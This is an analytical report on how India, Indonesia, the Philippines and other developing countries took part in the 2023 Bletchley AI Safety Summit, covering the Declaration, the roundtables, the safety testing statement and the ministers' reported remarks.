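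### Why a country with little frontier AI could sign

Signing committed the eight states to very little. The heaviest responsibilities in the Declaration concern companies that build frontier models, and none of the eight had such a company. The plan for risk-based policies did apply to them, but they could choose how and when to carry it out. The wording was also loose enough for rivals such as the United States and China to accept, so it was unlikely to constrain Rwanda or Chile. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, found few firm commitments in the text and attributed this partly to compromise between such rivals.

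Countries that signed the declaration could still work through other forums. The text refers four times to working with or through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and its related group on AI capacity building later attracted representatives of around 100 states, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2023 the Global Partnership on AI adopted a declaration in New Delhi that promoted the priorities of the Global South, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes.

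In return, the eight states could reasonably expect an invitation to the next summit, although the declaration did not guarantee one. They could also cite its sentence on capacity building in later negotiations and point out that the United States, China and the EU had all agreed to it.

The developing countries that signed made mostly political concessions. They accepted a joint agenda that was limited to frontier risk, left present harms to other bodies and included no programme for development. A government that later wanted strict regulation would also have to explain how this fitted with the "pro-innovation" approach it had recognised as important.

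The eight states' signatures also allowed the UK to claim to speak for much of the world. Its press release named nine countries as examples of those endorsing the Declaration, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Scully told Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population. That was true only because the eight states had signed. They have well over two billion people, while the other signatories together have about a third of the world's population.

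## Which meetings developing-country ministers took part in

India's minister spoke at the opening plenary, and Nigeria's very probably did too. Delegates from all eight states could also join the first day's closed roundtables. The summit split into two meetings on the second day, and none of the eight states appears in the published record of the smaller one, where leaders and AI companies discussed testing new models.

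### The opening plenary

Under the UK government's programme of 16 October, Donelan was to open the summit, followed by comments from "nations at the frontier of AI development" and from the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British government's team working on advanced models. Read literally, "nations at the frontier" excluded the eight states, but the UK ended up with a wider range of speakers.

Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow who chaired one of the roundtables, described the opening a week later in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*. She recalled "remarkably global representation", with ministers from China, India and Nigeria there to underline that AI was a challenge for governments everywhere. Data Center Dynamics reported on three other speakers in the same session: US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, Chinese vice-minister of science and technology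 Wu Zhaohui, and European Commission vice-president Věra Jourová.

India's speaker was Rajeev Chandrasekhar. The evidence that Nigeria's Bosun Tijani spoke is a little weaker, because Schaake named his country but not him, and "there" could mean only that he was in the room. But Condia quoted from a speech he gave "at the summit". Since reporters could not enter the roundtables, the plenary is the most likely place for it. Neither Schaake nor Data Center Dynamics mentions a speaker from the other six states.

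*Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence* (Akerele-Ogunsiji, 2024) summarises remarks by Tijani and by Ivan John Uy of the Philippines. Akerele-Ogunsiji founded Rise Networks, the Lagos social enterprise on the guest list, and attended the summit. Earlier evidence did not establish whether Uy attended, but her notes include a photograph of him, so he almost certainly did. Another photograph shows Philip Thigo, a Kenyan member of the UN's advisory body on AI, though the caption gives only his UN role.

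She did not record which session either minister spoke in. She also mixed in exchanges from X, and one phrase she attributes to Tijani, about Nigeria as a nation of innovators and entrepreneurs, closely matches a quotation that Condia links to a research scheme launched in October. Her notes are therefore better evidence of who attended Bletchley than of what they said in a particular session.

### The eight roundtables

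Two sets of four roundtables followed the plenary. One set covered risks, and the other covered what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do.

| Roundtable | Chair | Points on inequality or inclusion in the UK's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister | None |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
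| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister | None |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | AI threatens equality, including in development |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary | None |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Governments must act on the digital divide |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Cooperation should narrow global inequalities |
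| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | AI needs "geographical and linguistic inclusion" |

None of the chairs came from the eight states. The UK did choose chairs from outside the West for two of the four roundtables on risks. A Chinese academic chaired the one on unpredictable advances, and Singapore's minister chaired the one on loss of control. Chairs also had some influence over the record, because the UK government discussed the published points with them and not with all the participants.

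None of the official summaries shows which roundtables the eight states' ministers chose. The programme had delegates "break out" into the roundtables, so the four in each set probably ran at the same time. If so, a country with one delegate could take part in only two of the eight. Akerele-Ogunsiji, a guest from civil society who did not speak for Nigeria's government, spoke in two, one from each set. In the roundtable on society, she argued that countries with less data and technical skill faced a greater risk from misuse of frontier AI. In the one on national policy, she called for all classes of citizens to have a chance to scrutinise new technology.

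In her own account, Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, Finlay praised the presence of governments "not often around the usual AI tables" but did not name them. She wrote that people in her roundtable had rejected a choice between dealing with current harms and future ones.

### What the chairs reported aloud

The chairs reported back on a livestream at the end of the day, and Computer Weekly quoted several of them. McLean said she had left inclusivity until last "because it's the most important". She described large geographical differences in who gets to speak, who does research and who benefits, and said she wanted to avoid a technology "for a small number of languages". The written summary of her roundtable covers these points in one short sentence on inclusion and another on the concentration of power.

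Cuéllar spoke of respecting different countries' ways of operating and said AI must not become "a province in the Global North". The written summary of his roundtable doesn't include that phrase and has milder wording about sharing benefits to narrow global inequalities. It lists this as one of three priorities for the next twelve months, along with a shared understanding of frontier AI and coordinated safety research.

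McLean also said that inclusivity had come up "again and again" in other people's discussions, but the written summaries mention inequality or inclusion for only half of the roundtables. She may have meant only those roundtables. If not, the UK left some of what people said about inclusivity out of its summaries.

### The leaders' meeting and the safety testing statement

On 2 November, Sunak met his small group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that meeting, lists ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none of the eight states.

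The group consisted of the G7, the EU and three other rich countries. The ten companies came from only the United States, the United Kingdom and France, so Italy and six other countries took part without a company there. The lack of a frontier AI company therefore cannot alone explain why India was left out. The UK gave no reason in the statement, but Sunak may have preferred close partners for a discussion that touched on national security.

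Other evidence is consistent with the list. An AFP photograph of the leaders, published in The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023), shows politicians from Europe, the United States and Australia with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), Cuéllar, who attended the final closed session, names Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, among those present. They discussed, among other topics, how to engage "the full range of countries around the world".

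A country could still have been present without appearing in the statement. Hall and Ray (2023) reported in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders that day, although nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. They also wrote that all of the eight states except Chile took part in the summit's "deliberations", but did not specify which meetings.

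Most of the testing plan concerns countries where companies develop frontier models. Their governments agreed to play a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate those models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They would do this under their own laws and, where appropriate, with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

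The governments made a narrower promise to countries where people only use the models. They planned to share test results with countries where a model "will be deployed", if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They also said the plan did not reduce any such country's own responsibility and power to protect its citizens.

Suppose American testers found that a new chatbot wrote highly convincing fraud messages in Indonesian, and its developer was about to release it in Indonesia. The United States would plan to inform Indonesia, but it could decide the details were too sensitive to share. Indonesia could restrict the chatbot under its own laws, with or without the statement, but the statement gave it no right to demand the results, run its own tests or make the developer delay the release.

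A government also needs skilled people to interpret test results. The participants addressed this in the last sentence of the statement, saying they would "as appropriate, look to support" the development of safety testing capabilities with "developing country partners". They named no partner, budget or date, and "look to" is weaker than the "plan to" they used for most of their other intentions. The UK added that its new AI Safety Institute would help other countries develop their own capability. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named two countries as the institute's partners, the United States and Singapore.

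### Did Brazil, India and Indonesia join the testing commitment?

The testing statement does not name Brazil, India, Indonesia or China. A week after the summit, Cuéllar mistakenly wrote in the same Carnegie article that all four were among 28 governments that had signed a joint commitment to test models before release. Twenty-eight is the number of governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

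Cuéllar probably confused the Declaration with the separate plan for governments to ensure that outsiders evaluate AI models. The two are easy to confuse because the Declaration also calls on developers to test their models. Brazil, India and Indonesia endorsed the Declaration but did not join the plan.

The UK government attributed the testing plan to "a number of countries" in its Chair's Summary. It was less careful in its statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November, the day Cuéllar's article appeared. It credited "an unprecedented range of attendees" with several measures, including a joint agreement on testing, and did not say which countries had agreed to it.

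### The ministers' meetings

While Sunak's group met, Donelan was due to "reconvene international counterparts". The eight states' delegates probably attended these meetings, since those whose names are known all held digital or communications posts. The UK government published summaries of three roundtables held that day, all chaired by British ministers, but did not list who attended.

Donelan led a practical discussion of what should follow the summit. The summary calls for an inclusive approach "so that we do not leave anyone behind" and for countries to nominate members of the expert panel for the State of the Science report. It also says that "some ministers" were worried about AI-made disinformation and deepfakes in coming elections. The UK attributed no other point in the three summaries specifically to ministers.

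Donelan and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired a discussion of where AI was already useful. The examples included translation, disease diagnosis, universal healthcare coverage, fire and flood response, and more efficient food supply chains. Participants also discussed how AI could speed progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Of the recorded meetings, this one covered development the most, and its summary does not mention catastrophic risk. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, chaired the third roundtable, on priorities up to 2028, where participants called for investment in the skills of the public and governments.

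### Remarks without names

The Chair's Summary covers both days. A developing-country minister might well have made several of its points, but the UK credited them only to unnamed groups.

| Subject | Point recorded | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Digital divide | AI should help bridge digital and development divides | "Participants" |
| Technology stack | Developing countries may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects | "Participants" |
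| Data and computing power | Access to them is among the most critical requirements for AI safety | "Some participants" |
| Equity | The widest range of people should benefit from AI and be protected from its harms | "The participants" |
| Elections | People could soon use models to interfere with elections | "Several attendees" |

The point about computing power makes access a condition of safety, whereas wide access was treated as a danger in other parts of the summit. The UK listed equity and elections among more ambitious subjects for future sessions, so their inclusion does not mean that governments agreed to act on them.

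None of these remarks can safely be attributed to a particular country, because ministers shared the first day's roundtables with guests from outside government, and people from rich countries raised the same concerns. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told reporters that she wanted more voices from the Global South and that generative AI would probably widen global divides, according to Computer Weekly. A mention of elections doesn't identify a speaker's country either, since the United States and South Korea were due to hold national elections in 2024, as were India, Indonesia and Rwanda.

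Cuéllar's article has the same limitation, since he did not identify the delegates whose views he described. He recalled that some wanted attention to bias, disinformation and disruption of the labour market, while others stressed technology transfer and benefits for people in both developing and wealthier countries. By contrast, Schaake, who chaired a different roundtable, remembered that job losses "barely got mentioned".

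The press sometimes guessed the names missing from the UK's written summaries. McElroy (2023), in *Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats*, printed passages from the summaries as if they were quotations from the chairs. He quoted Singapore's minister as saying that it may be suitable to restrict or even pause some frontier AI development, but the sentence comes from the summary of the roundtable she chaired. She may have repeated it on the livestream, but she would have been reporting a discussion, so it does not show that Singapore wanted a pause.

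Who raised the initiatives mentioned in the Chair's Summary can likewise only be guessed. A Chilean delegate may well have raised the Santiago Declaration, an agreement on AI that Latin American and Caribbean governments had reached in Chile's capital the month before. But so may someone from UNESCO, which had helped to convene the Santiago meeting and was also invited to Bletchley. A delegate from Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda could have mentioned the African Union's planned AI strategy, as could a British official describing the UK's new aid programme for Africa.

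## What India's minister said

India's minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, spoke in the opening plenary on 1 November and joined two ministerial roundtables the next day. Although the plenary was livestreamed, no official transcript or full recording of his speech has been found. Quotations from it therefore come from Indian news agencies, which agree on the substance but differ on some of the wording.

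### The plenary speech

The fullest account is an ANI report, published in ThePrint as *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). Chandrasekhar called AI "the next big opportunity" for India. He said the country's digital economy was growing two and a half to three times as fast as the rest of its GDP, and that AI was a "kinetic enabler" of this growth. He had announced much the same theme on X before the summit, where, according to Business Standard's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar to bring India's perspective to UK's AI Safety Summit*, he wanted to discuss how AI could transform lives and speed up the digital economy while keeping "Digital Nagriks" (digital citizens) safe.

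"Words like AI for good are something I don't understand," he then said, and asked whether there was an AI for bad. He thought the future of technology should always be for the good. He was probably objecting to treating beneficial AI as a special category rather than the standard for all AI. India Education Diary's *Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar to participate in two-day "AI Safety Summit 2023"* (2023), a reprint of his own government's announcement from days earlier, gave "AI for Good" as the theme of his planned talks with other ministers.

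He then turned to accountability for harm to users, which two news agencies reported differently. ANI quoted him as wanting greater accountability "of those who use the platform", which would put the burden on the public. IANS, in DT Next's *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (2023), quoted him as wanting greater accountability "of platforms" for the safety of their users. The IANS version is almost certainly right, because ANI quoted him a few lines later as saying that innovators must show accountability and uphold the law, and the Indian government's account of the second day also refers to accountability for platforms.

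The minister argued for new rules so that AI would not go the same way as social media. He said that over the previous 10 to 15 years governments had let innovation "get ahead of regulation", and that this had led to the toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation" now found online.

Finally, he said that a coalition of nations, not just one or two countries, should shape the technology and the institutions that regulate it. He credited this idea to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (Dixit, 2023) gave the reasoning that a framework many countries support is sturdier and lasts longer than one run by a few. Chandrasekhar did not name the one or two countries in any of these reports, though the United States and China are the obvious candidates. EPR Magazine's *India prioritises AI safety in global collaboration at Bletchley Park* (2023) quoted him as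 saying "a handful" of countries, which would also cover a small group such as the G7. Its quotations are more polished than the agencies', so "one or two" is probably closer to what he said.

He does not mention biological weapons or loss of control in any of these reports. He may have discussed biological weapons later that day, since the official announcement said he would join the roundtable on the misuse of frontier AI, which covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. ANI repeated this as a plan, but no source confirms that he attended or records anything he said there.

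### The ministers' roundtables

The Indian government's website IndiaAI (2023) reported that Chandrasekhar took part in two sessions on 2 November, both called "Creating actions and next steps for future collaboration". The UK summarised two roundtables with that title. Donelan chaired one on shared risks and what should follow the summit, and she and James Cleverly chaired the other, on opportunities.

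The minister probably raised elections in the discussion of risks. The announcement before the summit said he would present India's view of disinformation and "electoral security" that day. The UK government noted that some ministers, whom it did not name, were worried about election deepfakes. He may well have been one of them, but the announcement shows only what he planned to say. The UK government also recorded a call for governments and industry to act together against disinformation.

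According to IndiaAI, he spoke in the discussion of opportunities about using AI to improve public services. Public services also come first in the UK's list of areas where AI was already useful. The UK's summary ends with a call for cooperation so that all parts of the world can benefit from "AI for Good", a phrase he had said the day before that he did not understand.

### The bilateral meetings

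Chandrasekhar also met four other ministers. India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023), a longer version of the Indian government's account, describes the meetings:

| Country | Minister | Subjects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Dara Calleary | Growing opportunities in AI |
| United Kingdom | Viscount Camrose | Harm to users from AI, and joint work on it in the coming months |
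| Australia | Ed Husic | Skilled workers, semiconductors, other critical technologies and cybersecurity |
| Netherlands | Alexandra van Huffelen | Common rules for AI among democracies |

All four countries are rich. The account mentions no meeting with any of the other seven states, although Chandrasekhar told Husic that the world was increasingly recognising the technological potential of India and the Global South.

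He proposed a narrower coalition to van Huffelen than he had in the plenary. He told her countries needed a consensus on the "do's and don'ts" of AI "among democratic nations", and an institutional framework that would set limits for platforms. That would exclude China, whose vice-minister had spoken in the same plenary. It also weakens his argument for a coalition, because if rules last longer when more countries support them, leaving out one of the two largest AI powers makes them less durable. He may have thought democracies could at least agree on something quickly.

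India had already shown a preference for a smaller group in May 2023. His senior colleague Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for communications and IT, said then that India would draft any AI law with "like-minded nations", according to the Times of India's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023). The announcement before Bletchley presented President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, as a sign that such countries were moving in the same direction as India.

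The Indian government's account also quotes Chandrasekhar on deepfakes, directly after its description of the Irish meeting. He said that more than 800 million Indians were online, that the country had already seen "very real harms" from deepfakes and disinformation, and that the conversation was "no longer purely academic".

### The Global Partnership on AI

At the summit, Chandrasekhar invited all nations to New Delhi in December 2023, when India was to host both the annual summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and an India AI summit. GPAI brings governments together with outside experts to work on practical AI projects. It had 29 members at the time, including the European Union.

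*Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), described how the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is organised. Ministers meet once a year. An executive council of officials meets three times a year, guides the work plan and approves the budget. Experts work in groups, supported by centres in Paris and Montreal.

The Indian government's account quotes Chandrasekhar as saying that India had taken a leading position on AI "in its capacity as the chair" of GPAI. This was premature, because Japan was the lead chair during Bletchley. GPAI members had elected India in November 2022 to a term in three stages, and Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists India as incoming chair in 2023 and lead chair in 2024. The Assam Tribune's *GPAI member countries adopt New Delhi declaration on AI, its responsible use* (2023) reported that the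 declaration GPAI ministers adopted in December thanked Japan as "2023 Lead Chair" and India as "Incoming Support Chair". Modi told the same gathering that India would preside the following year, according to PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023).

India was hosting the GPAI summit in December, and Chandrasekhar wanted it to be part of the series that had begun at Bletchley. Back in New Delhi on 3 November, he told reporters that the GPAI summit would continue the discussion of AI's risks and that countries would have a global framework in place by the next AI summit in South Korea (IANS, *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*, The Morung Express, 2023). The UK's own sequence of summits did not include New Delhi, but the UK's summary of Donelan's roundtable said that work on frontier risks should draw on existing initiatives "such as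 the Global Partnership on AI". Chandrasekhar could have suggested that wording, as could Japan's delegate, whose country was GPAI's lead chair.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced only another non-binding declaration, so the global framework did not arrive on his schedule. During India's year as lead chair, GPAI's members announced a partnership with the OECD that would bring together all OECD members and all GPAI countries "on equal footing", according to a declaration adopted in Belgrade (GPAI, 2024). In 2026 India hosted a summit in the Bletchley series, the first developing country to do so, according to DW.

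### Did he mention digital public infrastructure?

The phrase "digital public infrastructure" does not appear in the reports of Chandrasekhar's speech at Bletchley, the Indian government's account of the second day or the UK's summaries of his two roundtables. He came closest to the subject when he spoke about AI in public services and the growth of the digital economy. According to EPR Magazine, he also told other governments that technology had greatly improved the lives of Indians. He may have been thinking of India's identity and payment systems.

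He could have mentioned DPI without it being reported, since the agencies quoted only parts of his speech and the roundtables were closed. He also brought Abhishek Singh, the head of India's National e-Governance Division, a government body that runs digital public services. But DPI was also absent from the announced plan for his visit, so it was probably not one of his main messages.

The omission is surprising because DPI was central to India's diplomacy that autumn. Less than two months earlier, G20 leaders had welcomed the Indian-sponsored framework for it in their New Delhi declaration. One possible reason is that DPI did not fit easily into a meeting about the dangers of frontier models.

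### India's position on regulation earlier in 2023

In April 2023, Vaishnaw told parliament in a written reply that the Indian government was not considering "bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI, Deccan Herald reported in *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. By mid-May, he said the government was considering a framework for services such as ChatGPT, covering biased algorithms and copyright.

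In May, Chandrasekhar said that he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies and that India would regulate AI only through the "prism of user harm", according to BW Businessworld's *MoS Chandrasekhar says AI will be regulated only to prevent user harm*. He was firmer in June, when he said in The Statesman's *Will regulate AI and ensure it doesn't harm digital citizens* that India would regulate AI to make sure it did not harm digital citizens. The government planned to do this through the Digital India Act, a proposed law for emerging technologies in general.

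The change was smaller than the U-turn Mehra (2023) called it in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, since a government can decline to limit the growth of AI and still punish companies whose products hurt people. But it does contradict what Chandrasekhar told reporters on 3 November, that India had "always argued" that innovation must not get ahead of regulation, because in April his government had not planned any AI regulation.

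He also seems to have thought AI's abilities were limited. Mehra reports that in June he said AI posed little threat to jobs because it was "task-oriented" and could not reason or use logic, though it might in the next few years. If he believed this, he had little reason to fear that the models of 2023 would escape human control.

India's policy on regulating AI remained unsettled after the summit, so Chandrasekhar's speech at Bletchley gave only one minister's view of it. In March 2024 the Indian government issued an advisory that would have required companies to seek permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew and replaced it after sharp criticism. The Carnegie Endowment found that officials were divided. Chandrasekhar's ministry preferred a "light touch", and one official suggested that the advisory had resulted from another agency's influence.

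### User harm and the case for acting early

Chandrasekhar's examples of "user harm" were misinformation, deepfakes and toxic content, which people meet in products they already use. He did not define the term in the reported remarks. Suppose a pensioner in Lucknow sees a faked video of a bank official and sends her savings to a fraudster. A regulator concerned with user harm would ask what the platform had done to stop the video from spreading, and would care little whether the fraudster had made it with a frontier model or a small free program.

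The host's approach starts with the model, and testing the most capable models would do nothing about a fake video made with a small program. But an approach based on user harm can miss victims who never used an AI product, such as someone who dies in an epidemic started with an AI-designed pathogen. Platform liability also comes too late for a catastrophe, as there might be no company left to sue or no way to repair the damage.

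Chandrasekhar and his hosts were much closer on timing, as both wanted governments to act before the harm became widespread. Sunak argued from how grave the harm might be, while Chandrasekhar pointed to what had already happened with social media. Chandrasekhar's argument is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. But it assumes that AI resembles social media, and it gives no particular reason to prepare for dangers that social media never posed.

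The Indian minister also wanted more regulation than Sunak did and put more emphasis on legal accountability, though he saw less danger in frontier models. Binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, and Sunak said governments should understand AI before rushing to regulate it, according to an Associated Press report in Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

Mehra's article, published three months before the summit, makes the good objection that AI changes so fast that a comprehensive law may soon be out of date. He pointed out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act barely covered generative AI until ChatGPT appeared. He agreed that India should regulate according to risk and harm, but advised it to list the specific harms it might face and deal with them through existing agencies or narrow rules. This approach would suit deepfakes better than biological weapons,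 because a government can respond to a fraud after it happens but cannot safely wait for the first engineered epidemic.

On 3 November, Chandrasekhar said India had proposed at Bletchley that nobody should demonise technology to the point of regulating it out of existence. At a later conference in Bengaluru, he said he had told the summit that it was creating a narrative "demonising AI", according to Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar MoS IT cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI*. No report from the two days of the summit contains this warning. His question about "AI for bad" suggests a similar attitude, but is much milder than accusing the host of demonising AI.

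## What Indonesia, the Philippines, Brazil and Chile said

Indonesia's deputy minister, Nezar Patria, shared India's concern about deepfakes. He also asked for technology and a more open way of drafting summit texts. His remarks are much better documented than those of the other three delegations. The Philippines issued a statement two weeks before the summit, but there is little evidence of what its minister said there. No remarks by Brazilian or Chilean delegates are known, though both countries had signed a regional declaration on AI eight days before the summit opened.

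### Indonesia's list of threats

Patria's remarks are public mainly because his ministry released them, in written statements to the press and in longer extracts in the *Artificial Intelligence* issue (2023) of its magazine, Kominfo Next. He probably spoke in English, which the ministry translated into Indonesian and the state news agency, ANTARA (2023), translated back into English. The versions agree on the substance, but individual words may have changed in translation. For example, ANTARA has "deep-faking" where the magazine has *pemalsuan*, a general word for forgery.

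On 1 November, Patria said that AI could threaten humanity in several ways if people failed to anticipate them. He listed faulty algorithms, human bias, deepfakes, phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money), job losses, data privacy and legal problems such as copyright. AI could already cause or worsen all of these in 2023.

Kominfo Next introduces the same list with a sentence that ANTARA left out, in which Patria described "unpredictable" advances in AI as a source of critical threats and blamed a lack of confidence, planning and good intentions in the way people use AI. Unpredictable advances were the subject of one of the host's four roundtables on risk, so he may have been speaking there, although the ministry did not name his session that day. The host meant unforeseen abilities in the models, while Patria's explanation concerned people who plan badly or mean harm.

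He asked developers and users to plan for the short, medium and long term and to consider AI's effects throughout its life cycle. He called on countries to set up an inclusive global platform for regular discussion of how AI is developing and how people use it, and he appealed to everyone not to use AI to cause harm or make harm easier. He also wanted AI security to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, the three standard aims of information security. For a hospital, this means that strangers cannot read its records, nobody can alter them unnoticed, and doctors can open them when they need to.

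The last of the three appeals would do little by itself, since fraudsters are unlikely to comply with a deputy minister's request. The global platform was more practical, and Patria raised it again the next day.

### Technology transfer and the "three Ps"

Kominfo Next reports that Patria attended two sessions on 2 November. The first, on the risks of frontier AI and future collaboration, was very probably the roundtable Donelan chaired on shared risks and next steps. In that session, Patria proposed "three Ps" as a basis for working together: policy, platform and people.

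He said policy should benefit everyone and support "affirmative action", meaning measures such as narrowing the digital divide and transferring AI technology (Isaac gives the same explanation in English in *The Ministry of Communications and Informatics promotes 3P approach*). The platform was to be an inclusive multilateral forum where all stakeholders could voice their concerns openly. The magazine translates "platform" as "application", but his description makes clear that he meant a place for discussion, not software. Under "people", he called for investment in skills.

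A second ANTARA report (2023) is based on a ministry statement received in Jakarta on 3 November. In it, Indonesia asked for four things for developing countries, namely wider global cooperation, work between global and local companies, a narrower digital divide and help with technology transfer.

Technology transfer goes further than the right to use a product. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to detect fraudulent messages in Indonesian and Javanese. It could pay a foreign company for this service, but would then depend on that company for every improvement. With technology transfer, the company would also train engineers at a local firm and share enough of its methods for them to adapt and maintain the system. This is probably why Patria put cooperation with local companies next to technology transfer.

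But companies own most of this knowledge and make money by keeping it scarce. The governments at Bletchley had little of it to share themselves, though they could encourage companies to do so. Indonesia could offer access to a market of more than 270 million people, but Patria is not reported to have offered this. He also did not specify which technology he wanted. Training engineers carries little danger, but handing over a complete frontier model would raise the host's concern about the spread of dangerous capabilities.

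Patria also supported South-South cooperation, in which developing countries work with each other. For instance, Indonesia and Kenya could exchange methods for building language tools from small amounts of text. They could do this without permission or money from a rich country, but they would still have to get the most advanced chips and models from elsewhere.

Patria's third recommendation in the ANTARA report was that countries respect differences in their "role, capacity, and outlook". Each would develop and govern AI according to its means and still have a say in global discussions. UN climate negotiators have long used a similar principle, under which richer countries have heavier duties. The Bletchley Declaration already allowed for "national circumstances", but it included no call for richer countries to do more. Including "outlook" would also let countries disagree about what AI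 is for.

In his second session on 2 November, on opportunities and public services, Patria presented Indonesia as already building AI. He said the country had a system for identifying and countering disinformation and was adding natural language processing, software that analyses human language. The health ministry planned to use AI on large sets of medical data. A government scholarship programme was training civil servants and private-sector workers, with courses for AI developers and data scientists.

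He was therefore offering experience as well as asking for help. The published extracts do not show how well the disinformation system worked, or mention any safeguard against a government using such a system on its critics.

### Why the proposal on communiqués was a criticism

On 1 November, Patria expressed his "sincere appreciation" to the UK for the first international forum devoted to AI safety, ANTARA reported. He also proposed "a more inclusive and open discussion" of how communiqués are written, with all countries invited, according to ANTARA's second report. Governments usually issue a communiqué at the end of a meeting, but the Bletchley Declaration, which served that purpose, came out at the start.

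The UK had done nearly the opposite of what he proposed. It had circulated its draft only to the countries that were coming, and governments without an invitation had no formal part in the text at any stage. The UK government announced the agreement in a press release in which it also described "crucial talks" as still under way. ALnavío's *Casi 30 gobiernos alertan sobre las potenciales consecuencias catastróficas*, a Spanish news report, likewise described the text as agreed before the summit.

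Patria's request for a more open procedure suggests that he was dissatisfied with this one. He is not reported to have named the UK or the Declaration when he made the proposal, which let him object to the host's method while thanking the host. Diplomats often criticise a meeting by suggesting an improvement for the next one.

He could have been thinking only of future summits. ANTARA does not date the remark, but much of the same report matches what he said on 2 November, so he probably made it after the Declaration was published, when Indonesia had already endorsed the text and he could no longer change it. Still, asking for a more inclusive process next time implies that this one was not inclusive enough. Indonesia attended the summit, so he was also speaking up for countries that did not.

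Patria argued that a larger meeting could discuss AI safety more comprehensively. He thought more countries would come if the summit became a global platform like the meetings of the UN and the G20. The UN has 193 member states, but the G20 has only 19 countries and two regional unions, so it is smaller than the Bletchley summit. He may have cared less about the G20's size than about its methods. Its members meet every year, and their officials negotiate the final statement line by line. Indonesia knew that process well because it had chaired the G20 in 2022.

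A good argument for the British method is that Sunak had only a few months and wanted the United States and China to agree on the same text. If every government had been able to propose changes, the sentence on "catastrophic" harm might not have stayed in.

A much larger group, the members of UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), had already adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. According to Kominfo Next, Patria said that 193 countries had adopted it and that his government used it as a reference. The UK government wrote in its Chair's Summary that countries at Bletchley recognised it as having "the broadest current international applicability". The Recommendation shows that open drafting is possible, but UNESCO's members needed about two years to produce it, which would have been too long for a summit that the UK wanted to hold before the end of 2023.

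Indonesia soon made use of the Declaration despite its reservations. Back home, Patria told the public that it contained four "mandatory" principles: AI must be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. This was an exaggeration, because the text is not binding and uses "should" where he said "must". His ministry was drafting ethical guidelines for companies that program AI, and Kominfo Next describes their aims with the same four adjectives. The guidelines were not binding either, though at a consultation on 27 November Patria said Indonesia needed to start thinking about binding rules.

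In Seoul in 2024, he also said Indonesia was ready to host the first annual Global South forum on AI governance, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Usulkan Indonesia Jadi Tuan Rumah Tata Kelola AI Global*. By May 2026 he was speaking more about control, saying that AI must be kept in check to protect society and democracy, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia pushes for public protection in AI development* (2026). Neither statement is evidence of what he said at Bletchley.

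### The Philippine statement before the summit

Undersecretary Batapa-Sigue spoke for the DICT, the Philippine communications department, at the British ambassador's roundtable in Manila on 17 October. According to the UK government's account, she wanted to use AI's potential for the common good "while effectively guarding against its misuse". She said her department was eager to learn from other countries and work with them on research, shared knowledge and "coherent and clear standards and metrics".

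Batapa-Sigue's statement closely matched the UK's agenda, which included misuse, joint research and new standards. The UK's draft declaration, dated the day before the roundtable, called for "clear evaluation metrics". She may have read that draft or a British briefing, although such phrases are common in technology policy.

The participants in Manila also said that training, data literacy and transparency, more contact with stakeholders and the exchange of knowledge would help countries carry out AI policies. The UK government listed these among the objectives for the Philippines' participation in the summit. Most of them are forms of capacity building. Training matters a great deal in the Philippines because call centres and other outsourced office work employ more than a million people there, and AI could take over part of that work. This is a British account of an event at the British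 embassy, so it may give more space to what the two governments agreed on.

It is much less clear what Secretary Ivan John Uy said at Bletchley, and no direct quotation has been found. Akerele-Ogunsiji, the guest from Nigeria, summarised some of his remarks, but her notes are too imprecise to establish a Philippine position. The Manila news site Rappler explained the Declaration at length and listed the Philippines among its signatories, but quoted no Filipino official.

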